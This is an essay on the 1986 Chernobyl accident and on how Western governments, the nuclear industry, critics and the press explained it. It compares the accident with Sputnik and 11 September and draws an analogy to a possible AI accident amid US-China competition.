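# Chernobyl as a foreign accident that strengthened nuclear caution in the West

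## What happened at Chernobyl, and where did Western nuclear power stand in 1986?

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor of the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. For about ten days the wreck released radioactive material, which the wind spread across Europe. The accident was the most severe in the history of civilian nuclear power. Over the following years, Western publics turned further against their own nuclear plants, several governments dropped plans for new reactors, and states agreed on new nuclear safety treaties.

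The Soviet Union was the West's main rival, and a shock from a rival can just as easily make a country speed up as make it more cautious. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, Americans took it as proof that they had fallen behind, and Washington sped up its own space and missile programmes. This matters now because the United States and China are competing over artificial intelligence, and a serious AI accident in China might make Western governments more careful or alarm them into going faster. Chernobyl's effect on the West depended largely on what people in 1986 could believe about the reactor that blew up and about their own reactors.

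### How the Soviet reactor differed from Western ones

In the core of a nuclear reactor, uranium atoms split and give off heat, which is used to turn water into steam. The steam spins a turbine that drives a generator. Each splitting atom also releases neutrons, particles that can split more atoms and so keep the reaction going. These neutrons initially move too fast to do this well, so most power reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. A coolant, usually water, carries off the heat. Operators adjust the pace of the reaction with control rods, which absorb neutrons, lowering them into the core to slow it and pulling them out to let it speed up.

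Most Western reactors use ordinary water as both coolant and moderator. This gives some protection, because if the water boils away, the moderator goes with it and the chain reaction dies down. The fuel still stays hot enough to melt if nothing cools it. The reactor sits inside a containment, a strong, gas-tight building meant to hold in radioactive material if everything inside fails.

Chernobyl's reactors were of a Soviet type, the RBMK, in which water cooled the core but blocks of graphite moderated the reaction. Water in such a core mostly gets in the way of the reaction, because it absorbs some neutrons. When it turns to steam it absorbs fewer, while the graphite goes on slowing neutrons as before, and the power rises. More power makes more steam, which makes more power again. At full output other effects outweighed this one, but below about a fifth of full power they did not, according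 to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). (The IAEA, the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, promotes civilian nuclear power and works on its safety.)

The control rods also had a fault, which the IAEA's safety advisers described in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Most of the absorbing rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath them to keep water out of the channel when the rod was up. With the rod fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained below the graphite. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core, so an emergency shutdown could begin by strengthening the reaction there. Full insertion took 18 seconds. Engineers had noticed the effect in 1983 at Ignalina, an RBMK station in Lithuania. The chief designer warned the other plants and announced design changes, but never made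 them.

An RBMK also had no containment in the Western sense. Its designers enclosed parts of the cooling system in separate, strong compartments, and the space around the core could withstand the steam from two burst fuel channels out of nearly 1,700. If many more burst at once, the pressure would lift the heavy plate that covered the core and tear the remaining channels apart.

### The test and the explosion

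A test meant to make the Chernobyl reactor safer destroyed it. A reactor needs electricity to pump its cooling water, and if the outside supply fails, diesel generators take up to half a minute to start. Engineers at Chernobyl wanted to know whether the turbine, still spinning after its steam had stopped, could power the pumps in the meantime. An earlier attempt had failed. The operators submitted a modified version of the test to the safety authorities, heard nothing back, and went ahead, according to *Chernobyl'* (1987), a declassified CIA assessment.

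On 25 April the operators began to lower the reactor's heat output from 3,200 megawatts towards the 700 to 1,000 that the test required. The regional electricity dispatcher then asked them to keep supplying power, so they held the reactor at half output for many hours while xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. They resumed the reduction shortly after 11 p.m., and at about half past midnight output collapsed to 30 megawatts. They pulled out most of the control rods to raise it again but could reach only 200 megawatts, well within the range where steam increases an RBMK's power.

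The operators started the test anyway. Shutting off the steam slowed the turbine and the four cooling pumps that drew power from it. Less water flowed through the core, more of it boiled, and the power began to climb. The operators triggered an emergency shutdown, and nearly all the rods started down from their highest position, graphite first. The IAEA's advisers thought in 1992 that this movement of the rods may well have been the decisive contributory factor. According to Soviet calculations, the power reached a hundred times its normal maximum within four seconds. The fuel burst into fragments and the water around it flashed into steam. The explosion threw up the cover plate, which weighed at least 1,000 tonnes, and cut every cooling channel. Two or three seconds later, a second explosion hurled pieces of the core out of the building. Steam and chemical reactions supplied the force. The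 American Nuclear Society's *Chernobyl* explains that this was not an atomic blast.

Burning debris started more than 30 fires. Firefighters had put out the ones on the buildings by five in the morning, but the graphite in the core was burning, and its heat lifted radioactive material high into the air. From 27 April, helicopter crews dropped about 5,000 tonnes of sand, clay, lead, boron and dolomite onto the wrecked reactor. The release of radioactive material fell at first, rose again in early May because the dumped material trapped heat, and then dropped steeply after 5 May.

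Moscow knew of the explosion within hours. *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (1986), an urgent secret report dated 26 April from the deputy minister for power, Makukhin, informed the Communist Party's Central Committee. It contained reassuring details, such as the fire being out by 3:30. These may help to explain why, by the CIA's account, officials in the capital did not believe so grave an accident was possible until experts at the site saw parts of the core lying on the ground. The people of Pripyat, the plant workers' town three kilometres away, spent the whole of 26 April at home. Buses took some 47,000 people out of the area from the following afternoon.

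### How the news came out

The first public sign of the accident came from Sweden. At nine in the morning on Monday 28 April, a routine check at the Forsmark nuclear station north of Stockholm found radioactivity on the soles of an engineer's shoes, according to a chronology by Laka, a Dutch nuclear energy archive. Within an hour, staff had established that none of Forsmark's three reactors was leaking. The managers still shut the gates, and Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, reported the evacuation of 600 employees. Other Swedish plants found the same contamination, and the wind was blowing from the Soviet Union.

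A Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet agencies responsible for nuclear power, and all three told him they had no explanation, according to Schmemann's *New York Times* report, *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant*. At nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of four short sentences. It named the plant but did not include when the accident had happened or how much radiation had escaped, and its only mention of casualties was "Aid is being given to those affected." The state news agency, Tass, followed it with a dispatch about nuclear mishaps in the United States.

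The next day Moscow acknowledged two deaths, while officials in West Germany and Sweden said Soviet representatives had asked them how to put out a reactor fire. With so little information, foreign reporters passed along what they heard. The American news agency UPI (1986) carried a report of more than 2,000 dead, which nobody ever confirmed.

Soviet scientists gave the first full account four months after the accident, at an IAEA meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August. They described the reactor, the test and the release in detail and answered written questions from foreign experts, who found them franker than expected. The Soviet team put most of the blame on the operators, a judgment that the IAEA's advisers shared at the time but later revised.

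### Deaths, fallout and dose

Two workers died in the immediate aftermath. Another 134 plant staff and emergency workers developed acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a very large dose, and 28 of them died of it. These figures come from *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011) by UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee that assesses radiation. Western newspapers and governments at the time generally used the Soviet total of 31 deaths. The authorities evacuated 115,000 people in 1986 (contemporary sources give 135,000) and resettled another 220,000 in later years.

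The cloud drifted west and north at first, then in every direction as the wind changed. Two substances mattered most for the public. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, but it settled on grass, passed into cows' milk and collected in the thyroid glands of children who drank it. Caesium-137 takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity and lingers in soil and food. Where the fallout landed depended heavily on rain. *Chernobyl's Other Legacy* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) used measurements from across the northern hemisphere to show that wet places received 15 to 20 times as much as dry ones at the same distance from Chernobyl. Southern Bavaria had more than 20 times as much caesium as the area around Hamburg.

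How much harm radiation does depends on the dose. Scientists measure the energy that a body absorbs in grays, and they use another unit, the sievert, for a dose weighted by its likely effect on health. Most doses outside the plant came to thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts. UNSCEAR's averages look like this beside two everyday sources of radiation:

| Group or source | Average dose (millisieverts) |
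|---|---|
| Clean-up workers, 1986–1990 | 117 |
| People evacuated in 1986 | 31 |
| Residents of contaminated Soviet areas, 1986–2005 | 9 |
| People in the rest of Europe, 1986–2005 | 0.3 |
| Natural background, each year | 2.4 |
| One medical CT scan | about 10 |

Doses varied widely around the European average. Early American estimates, reprinted by Hohenemser and Renn, put the dose over 50 years at 4.2 millisieverts in Poland, 1.9 in Austria, 1.1 in Sweden, 0.95 in West Germany, about 0.2 in France and 0.004 in the United States. These estimates are probably too high because they don't account for bans on contaminated food, but the ranking gives a fair idea of which countries had reason to worry.

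The long-term toll is much less certain. *Backgrounder on Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that about 6,000 people who were children or adolescents in the most affected Soviet regions had developed thyroid cancer, and that 15 had died of it by 2005. Hohenemser and Renn projected up to 28,000 deaths from all cancers worldwide over 50 years, about 4,000 of them in Western Europe. Their projection assumes that risk is proportional to dose, even at very small doses. If very small doses do no harm, there may be hardly any such deaths. Statistics cannot settle the question, because about one person in five dies of cancer anyway. A West German parent in May 1986 therefore faced a risk that was probably tiny, but experts could not quantify it firmly, and it varied from one valley to the next with the rain.

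### Western nuclear power before the accident

Nuclear power was already in trouble in much of the West when the Chernobyl accident happened. The United States had the most reactors, with 101 commercially licensed in 1986 according to an IAEA article, but American utilities had ordered no new ones since 1978 and had cancelled or deferred many planned ones. Money was a large part of the reason. Plants took longer to build and cost far more than their owners had expected, interest rates were high, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecasters had assumed when the plants were ordered.

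On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The instruments showed the valve as closed, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency water, and about half of the core melted. Very little radioactivity got out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to people living nearby at about 0.01 millisieverts, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Yet some 144,000 people left their homes, public distrust grew, and the NRC tightened its rules on equipment, operator training and emergency planning.

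The planning rule gave opponents a new way to block a plant. Local authorities now had to draw up plans for an area of about ten miles around each plant, and the county around Shoreham, a reactor on Long Island, blocked its licence by refusing to submit one. John Ahearne, who chaired the NRC from 1979 to 1981, described this in an article for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. He also reported that the share of Americans against expanding nuclear power rose steadily after 1979, reaching nearly 70 per cent before Chernobyl.

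Western Europe was more divided. In November 1978, 50.5 per cent of Austrian voters rejected starting up a completed reactor at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. Two Swedish governments fell over nuclear power in the late 1970s. Sweden held a referendum in March 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, and all three options on the ballot included an eventual end to nuclear power. The gradual option won with 39.1 per cent, narrowly ahead of a faster one, and Sweden resolved to close its twelve reactors by 2010. By the mid-1980s those reactors supplied close to half of the country's electricity, and people in and around the government were hinting that the decision could be softened. Opponents in West Germany fought individual plants through mass demonstrations and in the courts. But France, which drew 65 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power in 1985, the highest share in the world, kept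 building reactors.

Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were tense in early 1986, though better than a few years before. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had met for the first time in Geneva in November 1985. In January Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, but the two governments still disagreed sharply about Reagan's missile defence plan. At home Gorbachev had begun to promote *glasnost*, a policy of greater openness.

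## How does a rival's recklessness differ from a rival's strength or aggression?

A foreign shock is a sudden event abroad that changes what a public or government believes about a danger. When it comes from a rival, people may take it as proof that the rival is strong or ahead (the capability reading), that the rival means harm (the aggression reading), or that the rival handles something dangerous carelessly (the recklessness reading). Their reading also affects how they see their own country and what they want done. When people read an accident as recklessness, they can blame only the rival or also blame the technology.

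| Reading | Belief about the rival | Belief about one's own country | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | It is strong or ahead | We have fallen behind | Match or beat it |
| Aggression | It means harm | We are a target | Deter or punish it |
| Recklessness, blame confined | Its design, operators or political system caused the accident | It could not happen here | Nothing at home |
| Recklessness, blame extended | It was careless with something that is dangerous anywhere | It could happen here | Make the technology safer, or use less of it |

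The political scientist Deborah Stone similarly divides the causes people give for social problems. *Developing Causal Stories*, from Maricopa Community Colleges, describes her four types as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. A hurricane is accidental because nobody is at fault, while a company that knowingly pollutes to protect its profits causes harm intentionally. Recklessness belongs with the inadvertent causes, which include carelessness and unforeseen side effects. Stone's scheme has no equivalent of the capability reading because it deals with harm, and a rival's success can alarm people without harming anyone.

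### Sputnik and 11 September

Sputnik alarmed Americans as a sign of Soviet strength. The satellite, launched on 4 October 1957, was a 184-pound metal sphere that only circled the earth and sent out radio signals, but many Americans worried that its rocket could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Cornell University Press' *Sputnik and the Race for Space* quotes Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator, who called the launch more proof of "growing Communist superiority" in missiles. Three months later, Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that an "urgent race" to control space had begun. The United States responded by building up its own strength. President Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, accepted a rise of about $2 billion in defence spending, partly because of a leaked report that also put the Soviets ahead in missiles. In 1958 Congress created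 NASA, the civilian space agency, and put federal money into teaching science and mathematics. People still speak of a "Sputnik moment" when a rival pulls ahead, as some American investors did in 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 were clearly deliberate. Members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist network sheltered by Afghanistan's Taliban government, flew hijacked airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, and nearly 3,000 people died. A week later the U.S. Congress' *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) became law. It let the president use force against any nations, organisations or people he judged to have planned or aided the attacks or harboured those responsible. Its stated purpose was to prevent further attacks. In the *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* (2001), President George W. Bush also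 spoke of punishment, calling the attacks "an act of war" and telling the Taliban to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders or share their fate. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October.

### Where the blame for an accident falls

People could read Chernobyl as evidence of Soviet recklessness alone or of recklessness in nuclear power more broadly. Those who blamed only the Soviets could point to the reactor's graphite core, its lack of a Western-style containment, or the operators' decision to go ahead with the test. Others could answer that Three Mile Island had been an American reactor with American operators. Both sides could accept each other's facts, since Chernobyl's RBMK reactor was more dangerous than most Western reactors, and Western reactors could still fail in their own ways.

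People can also blame the accident on the shift on duty that night, the reactor type, the Soviet political system or nuclear power as a whole. The Soviet team in Vienna blamed the operators, nearly the narrowest choice, which spared the design of the other RBMKs. The blame extends to plants in Bavaria and Pennsylvania only if people blame nuclear power as a whole. Someone who blames anything narrower has no reason to change anything at home, and may even become more confident in domestic reactors.

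*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) helped to explain why people so often go further. Slovic, an American psychologist, argued that an accident matters partly because people treat it as a signal of how likely more and worse accidents are. A train crash can kill many people without changing much, because trains are familiar and everyone knows that they sometimes crash. A small accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous consequences if people take it as a warning that the experts do not have the technology under control. Slovic's main example was Three Mile Island, which killed nobody but cost the nuclear industry and the wider economy a great deal of money.

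Surveys had already suggested which technologies would produce strong signals. When researchers asked lay people to rate many different hazards, the answers fell roughly along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, and nuclear power scored high on both. Hazards scored high on dread if they seemed uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and high on unfamiliarity if they were new and their effects were invisible or took years to appear.

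This reaction makes some sense. Reactors have a short safety record, so one explosion adds much more to it than another crash adds to the long record of trains, and it may show that the engineers' estimates were wrong. It is harder to say how much the explosion shows about a different type of reactor, and Slovic's idea does not resolve that question. A reactor engineer had many reasons to treat the RBMK as a separate technology, but a West German parent who had never heard of a moderator had little reason to do so.

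*Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared two small surveys, one from just before the accident and one from just after. Respondents in the second survey dreaded nuclear power more, but they also thought its risks were better known and rated its severity lower. On Slovic's account, more dread should make the next accident a stronger signal, while more familiarity should make it a weaker one. The samples were too small to show how Western opinion as a whole had changed.

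### Intent, blame and the wish to punish

People respond very differently to a harmful act depending on whether they see malice or carelessness in it. In an experiment reported in *When empathy leads to aggression*, participants recommended punishments averaging about 55 points for hurting someone deliberately and 21 for doing so by accident. Participants in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* also rated deliberate harms as more severe than accidental ones, although the researchers had matched the harms for size. Judges and attorneys did the same, though they rated accidental harms as less severe than other people did. A death toll from an attack may therefore seem worse than the same toll from an accident.

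People still blame others for accidents. *Moral judgment as information processing* reviews experiments in which participants read about Jenny, who was welding next to a partner in a sculpture class. The researchers varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she expected to, and whether the partner got burned. Judgments of how wrong Jenny's action was depended almost entirely on what she wanted and believed, but judgments of blame also depended on whether the partner got burned. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for recklessness. People blame and punish the same reckless act more harshly when it causes severe harm, partly because the harm makes them think the person was more careless.

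According to *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, people also blame someone for harm they think that person should have foreseen. By that standard, the RBMK's chief designer was to blame for the accident even though he meant no harm. He had warned other plants about the control rods but never made the changes he had announced.

Emotions help to explain why an attack so often leads to retaliation. Wayne (2023), in *Terrified or Enraged?*, surveyed 5,499 American adults and showed participants an invented news report of a terrorist attack. Some of them wrote about aspects of terrorism that made them angry, afraid or reassured. Both anger and fear increased support for retaliation, but only anger increased the wish to retaliate as punishment. Wayne explains that people become angry when they judge an act to be deliberate and unjust, while fear comes from a sense of personal danger and inclines them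 to avoid it. Wayne did not test industrial accidents, but if the pattern carries over, an unintended reactor explosion should produce more fear and less anger than an attack, and people who are afraid of reactors can do more about one nearby than about one in Ukraine.

Rivalry makes this less certain, because people are less willing to believe in an opponent's innocence. Kupfer and colleagues describe a study of strong partisans in the United States. When these participants learned that a wrongdoer had acted by accident or for a good reason, they reduced their blame less if the wrongdoer was from the other side. In another study, participants saw more intent in the acts of a political or racial outgroup than in those of their own group, even when they had identical information about both. *Inferring Intentions from Consequences* (Chu, Holmes and Traven, 2020) reports two survey experiments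 in which people more readily judged a wartime action to be intentional when its consequences were morally bad. A terrible accident in a rival country could therefore look deliberate to people who would have believed an ally's explanation that the same event was an accident. People have taken some other accidents in rival states as signs of hostility or strength.

### Competing readings of the same event

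Americans also reacted to Sputnik in different ways. Five days after the launch, President Eisenhower told reporters in *The President's News Conference* (1957) that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He said that the Soviets had merely put "one small ball in the air" and that the American satellite programme had never been a race, but he admitted that the launch proved the Soviets had very powerful rockets. According to NASA's history of the period, Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, thought the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States a favour. No country had protested when Sputnik passed overhead, which set a useful precedent for American spy satellites.

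The evidence could support both views. Sputnik's weight impressed American scientists, but the Soviets needed a powerful rocket partly because they could not yet make small, light instruments. Photographs from U-2 spy planes also showed Eisenhower that the Soviets were still testing long-range missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them, but he could not tell the public this without revealing the flights.

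Yet Eisenhower acted partly on the view that Sputnik showed Soviet capability. The day before he played down the satellite to reporters, he asked for an army rocket to be prepared to launch an American one. He then ordered an urgent review of the missile programme, though Time's *The Race to Come* reported that the government did not plan a "dollars-be-damned" crash effort in the meantime.

The response to 11 September was mixed as well. In the speech that threatened the Taliban, Bush promised more air marshals, new measures against hijacking and an Office of Homeland Security. Treating an attack as aggression can therefore lead to stricter safety rules at home as well as war abroad. But he also promised direct assistance to keep the airlines flying. The new measures were meant to keep attackers off aircraft and did not reflect doubts about air travel itself, whereas people who extended the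 blame after Chernobyl doubted nuclear power itself.

Which interpretation spreads depends partly on who promotes it. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern and large economic losses. They argued that news media, officials and campaign groups strengthen or weaken signals about a hazard as they pass them on.

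Something similar happened with Sputnik, where the uproar took several days to build. Less than two weeks after the launch, Charles Brewton, a Democrat with a reputation for political judgment, went to see Johnson's adviser George Reedy. As Reedy recalled in NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998), Brewton said that space could "clobber the Republicans" and make Johnson president. Reedy stayed up most of that night reading about it and wrote Johnson a long memorandum the next day. In late November, Johnson opened Senate hearings on the supposed "missile gap", at which 73 expert witnesses testified, according to NASA's *60 years ago*.

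The historian Yanek Mieczkowski, whose work the Cornell chapter discusses, argues that most Americans never panicked. In his view, politicians and journalists created the crisis, and defence companies and scientists joined in for a chance at government money. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also had reasons to encourage it. He told the *New York Times* that the United States would already have launched a satellite if it had an intercontinental missile. Eisenhower had an interest in playing down the crisis, since his critics blamed the Soviet lead on his tight budgets.

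The Soviet rocket was real evidence of capability, even if self-interest led people to emphasize it, and some of those who raised the alarm sincerely believed that their country was in danger. Reedy, looking back after more than 30 years, remembered being persuaded by the importance of space as well as by the politics. After Chernobyl, Western nuclear companies had an obvious interest in limiting the blame, and the groups that had fought reactors since the 1970s had just as obvious an interest in extending it.

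## How did Western leaders, industry and media explain the accident?

President Reagan was travelling to a summit in Tokyo when he learned of Chernobyl, so his government gave its first full account of the accident from a hotel in Bali. On 29 April, aboard Air Force One, he set up a task force of nine agencies to follow the fallout, while a State Department official in Washington offered the Soviets humanitarian and technical help. The next morning his spokesman, Larry Speakes, read a statement to the press (Reagan Library, 1986). Speakes expressed regret, described the burning graphite and hoped that Moscow would meet its international obligation to share information. He also mentioned that Britain had once had a graphite reactor fire, with much less contamination.

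Speakes was sharper in a second statement on 1 May, also from the Reagan Library. He complained that the Soviets were keeping "a close hold" on information. He then answered reporters' questions about five American government reactors that had no containment, and defended them. Four of them, at Savannah River in South Carolina, made material for nuclear weapons. The fifth, at Hanford in Washington State, produced both plutonium and electricity and had a graphite core like Chernobyl's. Speakes called the graphite and the liquid coolant "the only similarity" between Hanford and Chernobyl, but then conceded that neither had a containment dome. He said that filters at Hanford would catch 99.9 per cent of any escaping particles.

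In his radio address from Tokyo on 4 May, Reagan offered sympathy and help after the accident. He then contrasted the leaders of free nations, who were meeting to deal openly with common problems, with a Soviet government that refused to tell its neighbours about a common danger. "The Soviets owe the world an explanation," he said, according to the Reagan Library's text. He did not mention how the reactor was built.

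The leaders at the Tokyo summit defended nuclear power. They represented the European Community and seven countries that all ran reactors: the United States, Japan, West Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada. In the *Tokyo Economic Summit Conference Statement on the Soviet Nuclear Reactor Accident* (1986), issued on 5 May, they declared that nuclear power, if properly managed, would be "an increasingly widely used source of energy". They said that each of their countries "meets exacting standards" and promptly reports its accidents, which the Soviet Union had not done. They also asked for a treaty requiring states to share information about nuclear emergencies.

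### Gorbachev's reply

Gorbachev first spoke publicly about the accident on television on 14 May, 18 days after it happened. He reported nine deaths and 299 people in hospital with radiation sickness, and assured viewers that the worst was over. He then accused governments, politicians and media in some NATO countries, above all the United States, of an unbridled anti-Soviet campaign (Gorbachev 1986, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)*, the Russian text of the speech). He said they wanted to discredit Soviet foreign policy and draw attention away from his proposals on nuclear weapons, and that the leaders in Tokyo had used Chernobyl for the same purpose.

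Gorbachev also denied that Moscow had been slow to share information. He claimed that American authorities had taken ten days to inform Congress about Three Mile Island and months to inform the rest of the world. This was false, since hundreds of reporters had reached the plant within about a day. He used the American accident to make a broader point, that Chernobyl and the accidents at American, British and other plants together raised serious questions for every state. This moved some of the blame from the Soviet system to the technology. But he did not want to give up nuclear power, telling viewers that the world economy could hardly develop without it, and he proposed an international system for reporting accidents.

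The White House replied to Gorbachev's speech the same day. In the Reagan Library's text of the reply, it welcomed his safety proposals and denied any attempt to "make political capital out of the Chernobyl tragedy". It called any errors in press reports "an inevitable result of the extreme secrecy" in the first days. The Reagan Library's *Nuclear Accident* (1986), a folder of White House papers, includes an earlier draft with a note suggesting that officials hand out the dates of the Three Mile Island announcements. "We have Gorbachev cold on this one," the drafter wrote. The British embassy in Moscow found "no real hint of apology" in the speech. A Western diplomat quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning* thought Gorbachev was doing what he accused the West of doing, by using the accident to promote a ban on nuclear tests.

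The American denial was not quite true. A week earlier Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, had written a memo about the Soviet "PR fiasco". According to a summary of Matlock (1986) in *National Security Council Jack Matlock Memo on Strategy for US-Soviet Relations*, he warned that exploiting it too much could cause a backlash and suggested indirect ways to benefit from it. The complaint about secrecy was still justified, because radioactive material had reached Sweden before any warning did. Politicians with no part in Matlock's strategy were just as angry. The Associated Press reported on 30 April that the Danish prime minister had called the silence "totally unacceptable" and that an Italian Communist senator had also condemned it.

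### "It couldn't happen here"

The White House wanted to criticise Moscow without harming the American nuclear industry. Time's *Deadly Meltdown* described officials in Bali as eager to take advantage of Soviet secrecy, but afraid that the accident would hurt American nuclear power and help disarmament campaigners. One White House aide did not want "the hysteria building around the Soviet accident" to spread to the American power industry. Speakes told reporters that American plants were "quite different from the Soviet system" and had extra safety systems.

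Blaming Soviet design and secrecy served both to criticise Moscow and to defend American reactors. If the reactor had exploded because Soviet engineers left out the containment, then Moscow was at fault and American reactors, which had one, were safe. Reagan had criticised the Soviet government for its secrecy, and Carl Walske, president of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, used that secrecy to vouch for American reactors. On 29 April he told The MacNeil/Lehrer NewsHour, an American television programme, that his industry operated "in a glass house". He argued that critics could read its safety rules and attack them, and that this made the whole system safer.

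The industry had a lot to lose. Utilities were still building 27 reactors, and Congress was considering bills to limit the industry's liability for accidents and make licensing easier. Shares in companies with large nuclear investments fell sharply on 29 April. Furlow (1986) reported in *Environmental Groups, Nuclear Industry Joust Over Chernobyl Disaster* that when Walske was asked that day about the chances of such an accident in the United States, he replied, "I don't think it's possible". Ed Davis, the head of the industry's lobbying organisation, said the Soviets had clearly "taken some shortcuts" and that he expected the public to see the contrast.

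Walske and Davis were partly right about the design, but they were speaking before anyone in the West knew what had caused the explosion. The Associated Press also carried an incorrect claim, which it attributed to the IAEA, that only the Soviet Union ran civilian power reactors without containments. Britain's oldest commercial reactors, the Magnox type, had graphite cores and no containment building.

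The nuclear industry defended itself by blaming the accident on Soviet recklessness, so that recklessness cannot by itself explain why people in the West became more cautious about nuclear power at home. They also had to believe that their own reactors could fail, which the industry's critics tried to show.

### The critics' answer

A coalition of 18 environmental and safety groups held a news conference on the day that Walske ruled out an American Chernobyl. They accused the Soviets of acting irresponsibly by not warning their neighbours, but said that Americans would also face the risk of a similar accident as long as they had reactors. They called on Congress and the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, to stop loosening safety rules, and they wanted the country to give up nuclear power in the long run.

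Not every member went so far. James MacKenzie, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had endorsed the coalition's statement, denied on the NewsHour that evening that his group wanted to eliminate nuclear power. He agreed that containments made an accident like Chernobyl much less likely in the United States, but said that an explosion of steam or hydrogen might rupture one and that inspectors had sometimes found valves and doors open that should have been shut.

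Doroshaw (1986) made a more aggressive case in *The Exception or the Rule*. She was a lawyer for Three Mile Island Alert, which had fought the plant's reopening. She argued that 49 American reactors had containments strikingly similar to Chernobyl's. These "pressure suppression" containments condense escaping steam with water or ice, so the building can be smaller and weaker. She quoted a 1972 letter in which Joseph Hendrie, a future chairman of the NRC, warned that reversing the policy of accepting them "could well be the end of nuclear power".

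Chernobyl's builders had also used water to condense steam, but they had not put the core inside a strong building, so the similarity was weaker than Doroshaw suggested. Her worry about the American buildings was better founded, because three reactors with General Electric's pressure suppression containments melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011 and released large amounts of radioactive material. She also cited an NRC estimate of a 50-50 chance of another severe core melt in the United States within 20 years, but none occurred.

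Hanford was the critics' easiest example. At a House hearing on 29 April, John Seiberling, an Ohio Democrat, got James Vaughan, an Energy Department official, to admit that the Soviet accident might be relevant to the Hanford reactor. Walske and the department argued that Hanford and the Savannah River plants ran under less strain than commercial reactors and needed less protection. Thomas Cochran, a scientist at the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, replied that the Soviets had said the same about their design.

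Critics also challenged the contrast over secrecy. In *It Can Happen Here*, a column in Harvard's student newspaper, Oconnor argued that Washington had been just as stingy with information about Three Mile Island. The company that ran the plant did mislead people. On the first day its spokesmen denied that any significant radiation had been recorded and ruled out a meltdown. One of its vice presidents later told reporters that he did not see why the company had to tell them "each and every thing we do". But radio news soon contradicted the company, whereas nobody in Pripyat could have heard such a broadcast on 26 April. The mayor of nearby Middletown told the Associated Press that an official had assured him no radiation had escaped, and that he heard the opposite on his car radio 20 seconds later.

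Soviet officials had once been just as confident as Walske. Dick Thornburgh, who was governor of Pennsylvania during the Three Mile Island accident, visited the Soviet Union in November 1979 and tried to pass on what he had learned about evacuations. He later told the Associated Press that his hosts had said safety was "a solved problem", that they had little need for containments, and that they could build a reactor in Red Square.

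### Secrecy and the death toll

Journalists had almost nothing official to report in the first two days, and the number of dead became the main question. The NewsHour opened on 29 April with both the Soviet figure of two and UPI's, which it gave as 2,100. Donald Kimelman, the *Philadelphia Inquirer*'s correspondent in Moscow, believed the lower one. He reasoned that if Soviet officials had wanted to hide the number, they would have said nothing rather than risk being contradicted later. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist, thought either figure possible but pointed out that people with fatal radiation injuries often take a week to die.

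Kimelman was right, since only two people had died by then. Yet Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, called the Soviet figure "frankly preposterous". The White House later insisted that the government had never encouraged inaccurate reporting, but Adelman had dismissed a correct number on the evening news. Other American politicians were more careful. Senator Patrick Leahy, the Democratic vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said he had seen nothing to suggest that huge numbers were dead.

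Much of what the press learned came from American intelligence. Officials leaked details that only a spy satellite could have provided, and members of Congress talked to reporters after secret briefings. After one briefing, Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, said radiation might be up to a million times worse than the worst anyone had feared at Three Mile Island. False reports of a meltdown in a second reactor also spread, which Speakes could not confirm.

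Exaggerated Western reports helped Moscow. Soviet television broadcast a photograph of the damaged building on 30 April and complained about Western rumours of thousands of deaths. The commentator claimed the picture proved the damage was lighter than reported, though Time noted that part of the roof had blown off. Two weeks later Gorbachev cited stories of mass graves and a deserted Kiev as evidence of Western malice. The White House was largely right to blame such mistakes on Soviet secrecy, but editors had still chosen to run a single agency's figure, which a reporter in Moscow doubted.

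European newspapers went further than their governments in blaming the Soviet system. *Svenska Dagbladet* in Stockholm called Soviet society "far too primitive" for nuclear power. *Die Welt*, a conservative West German paper, called the accident a crime, and so did a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania. The congressman was accusing Moscow of failing to report the accident, not of meaning to hurt anyone. West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, demanded that the Soviets close all their similar plants until they knew the cause, but he did not ask for West German plants to close.

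### How the press framed nuclear power

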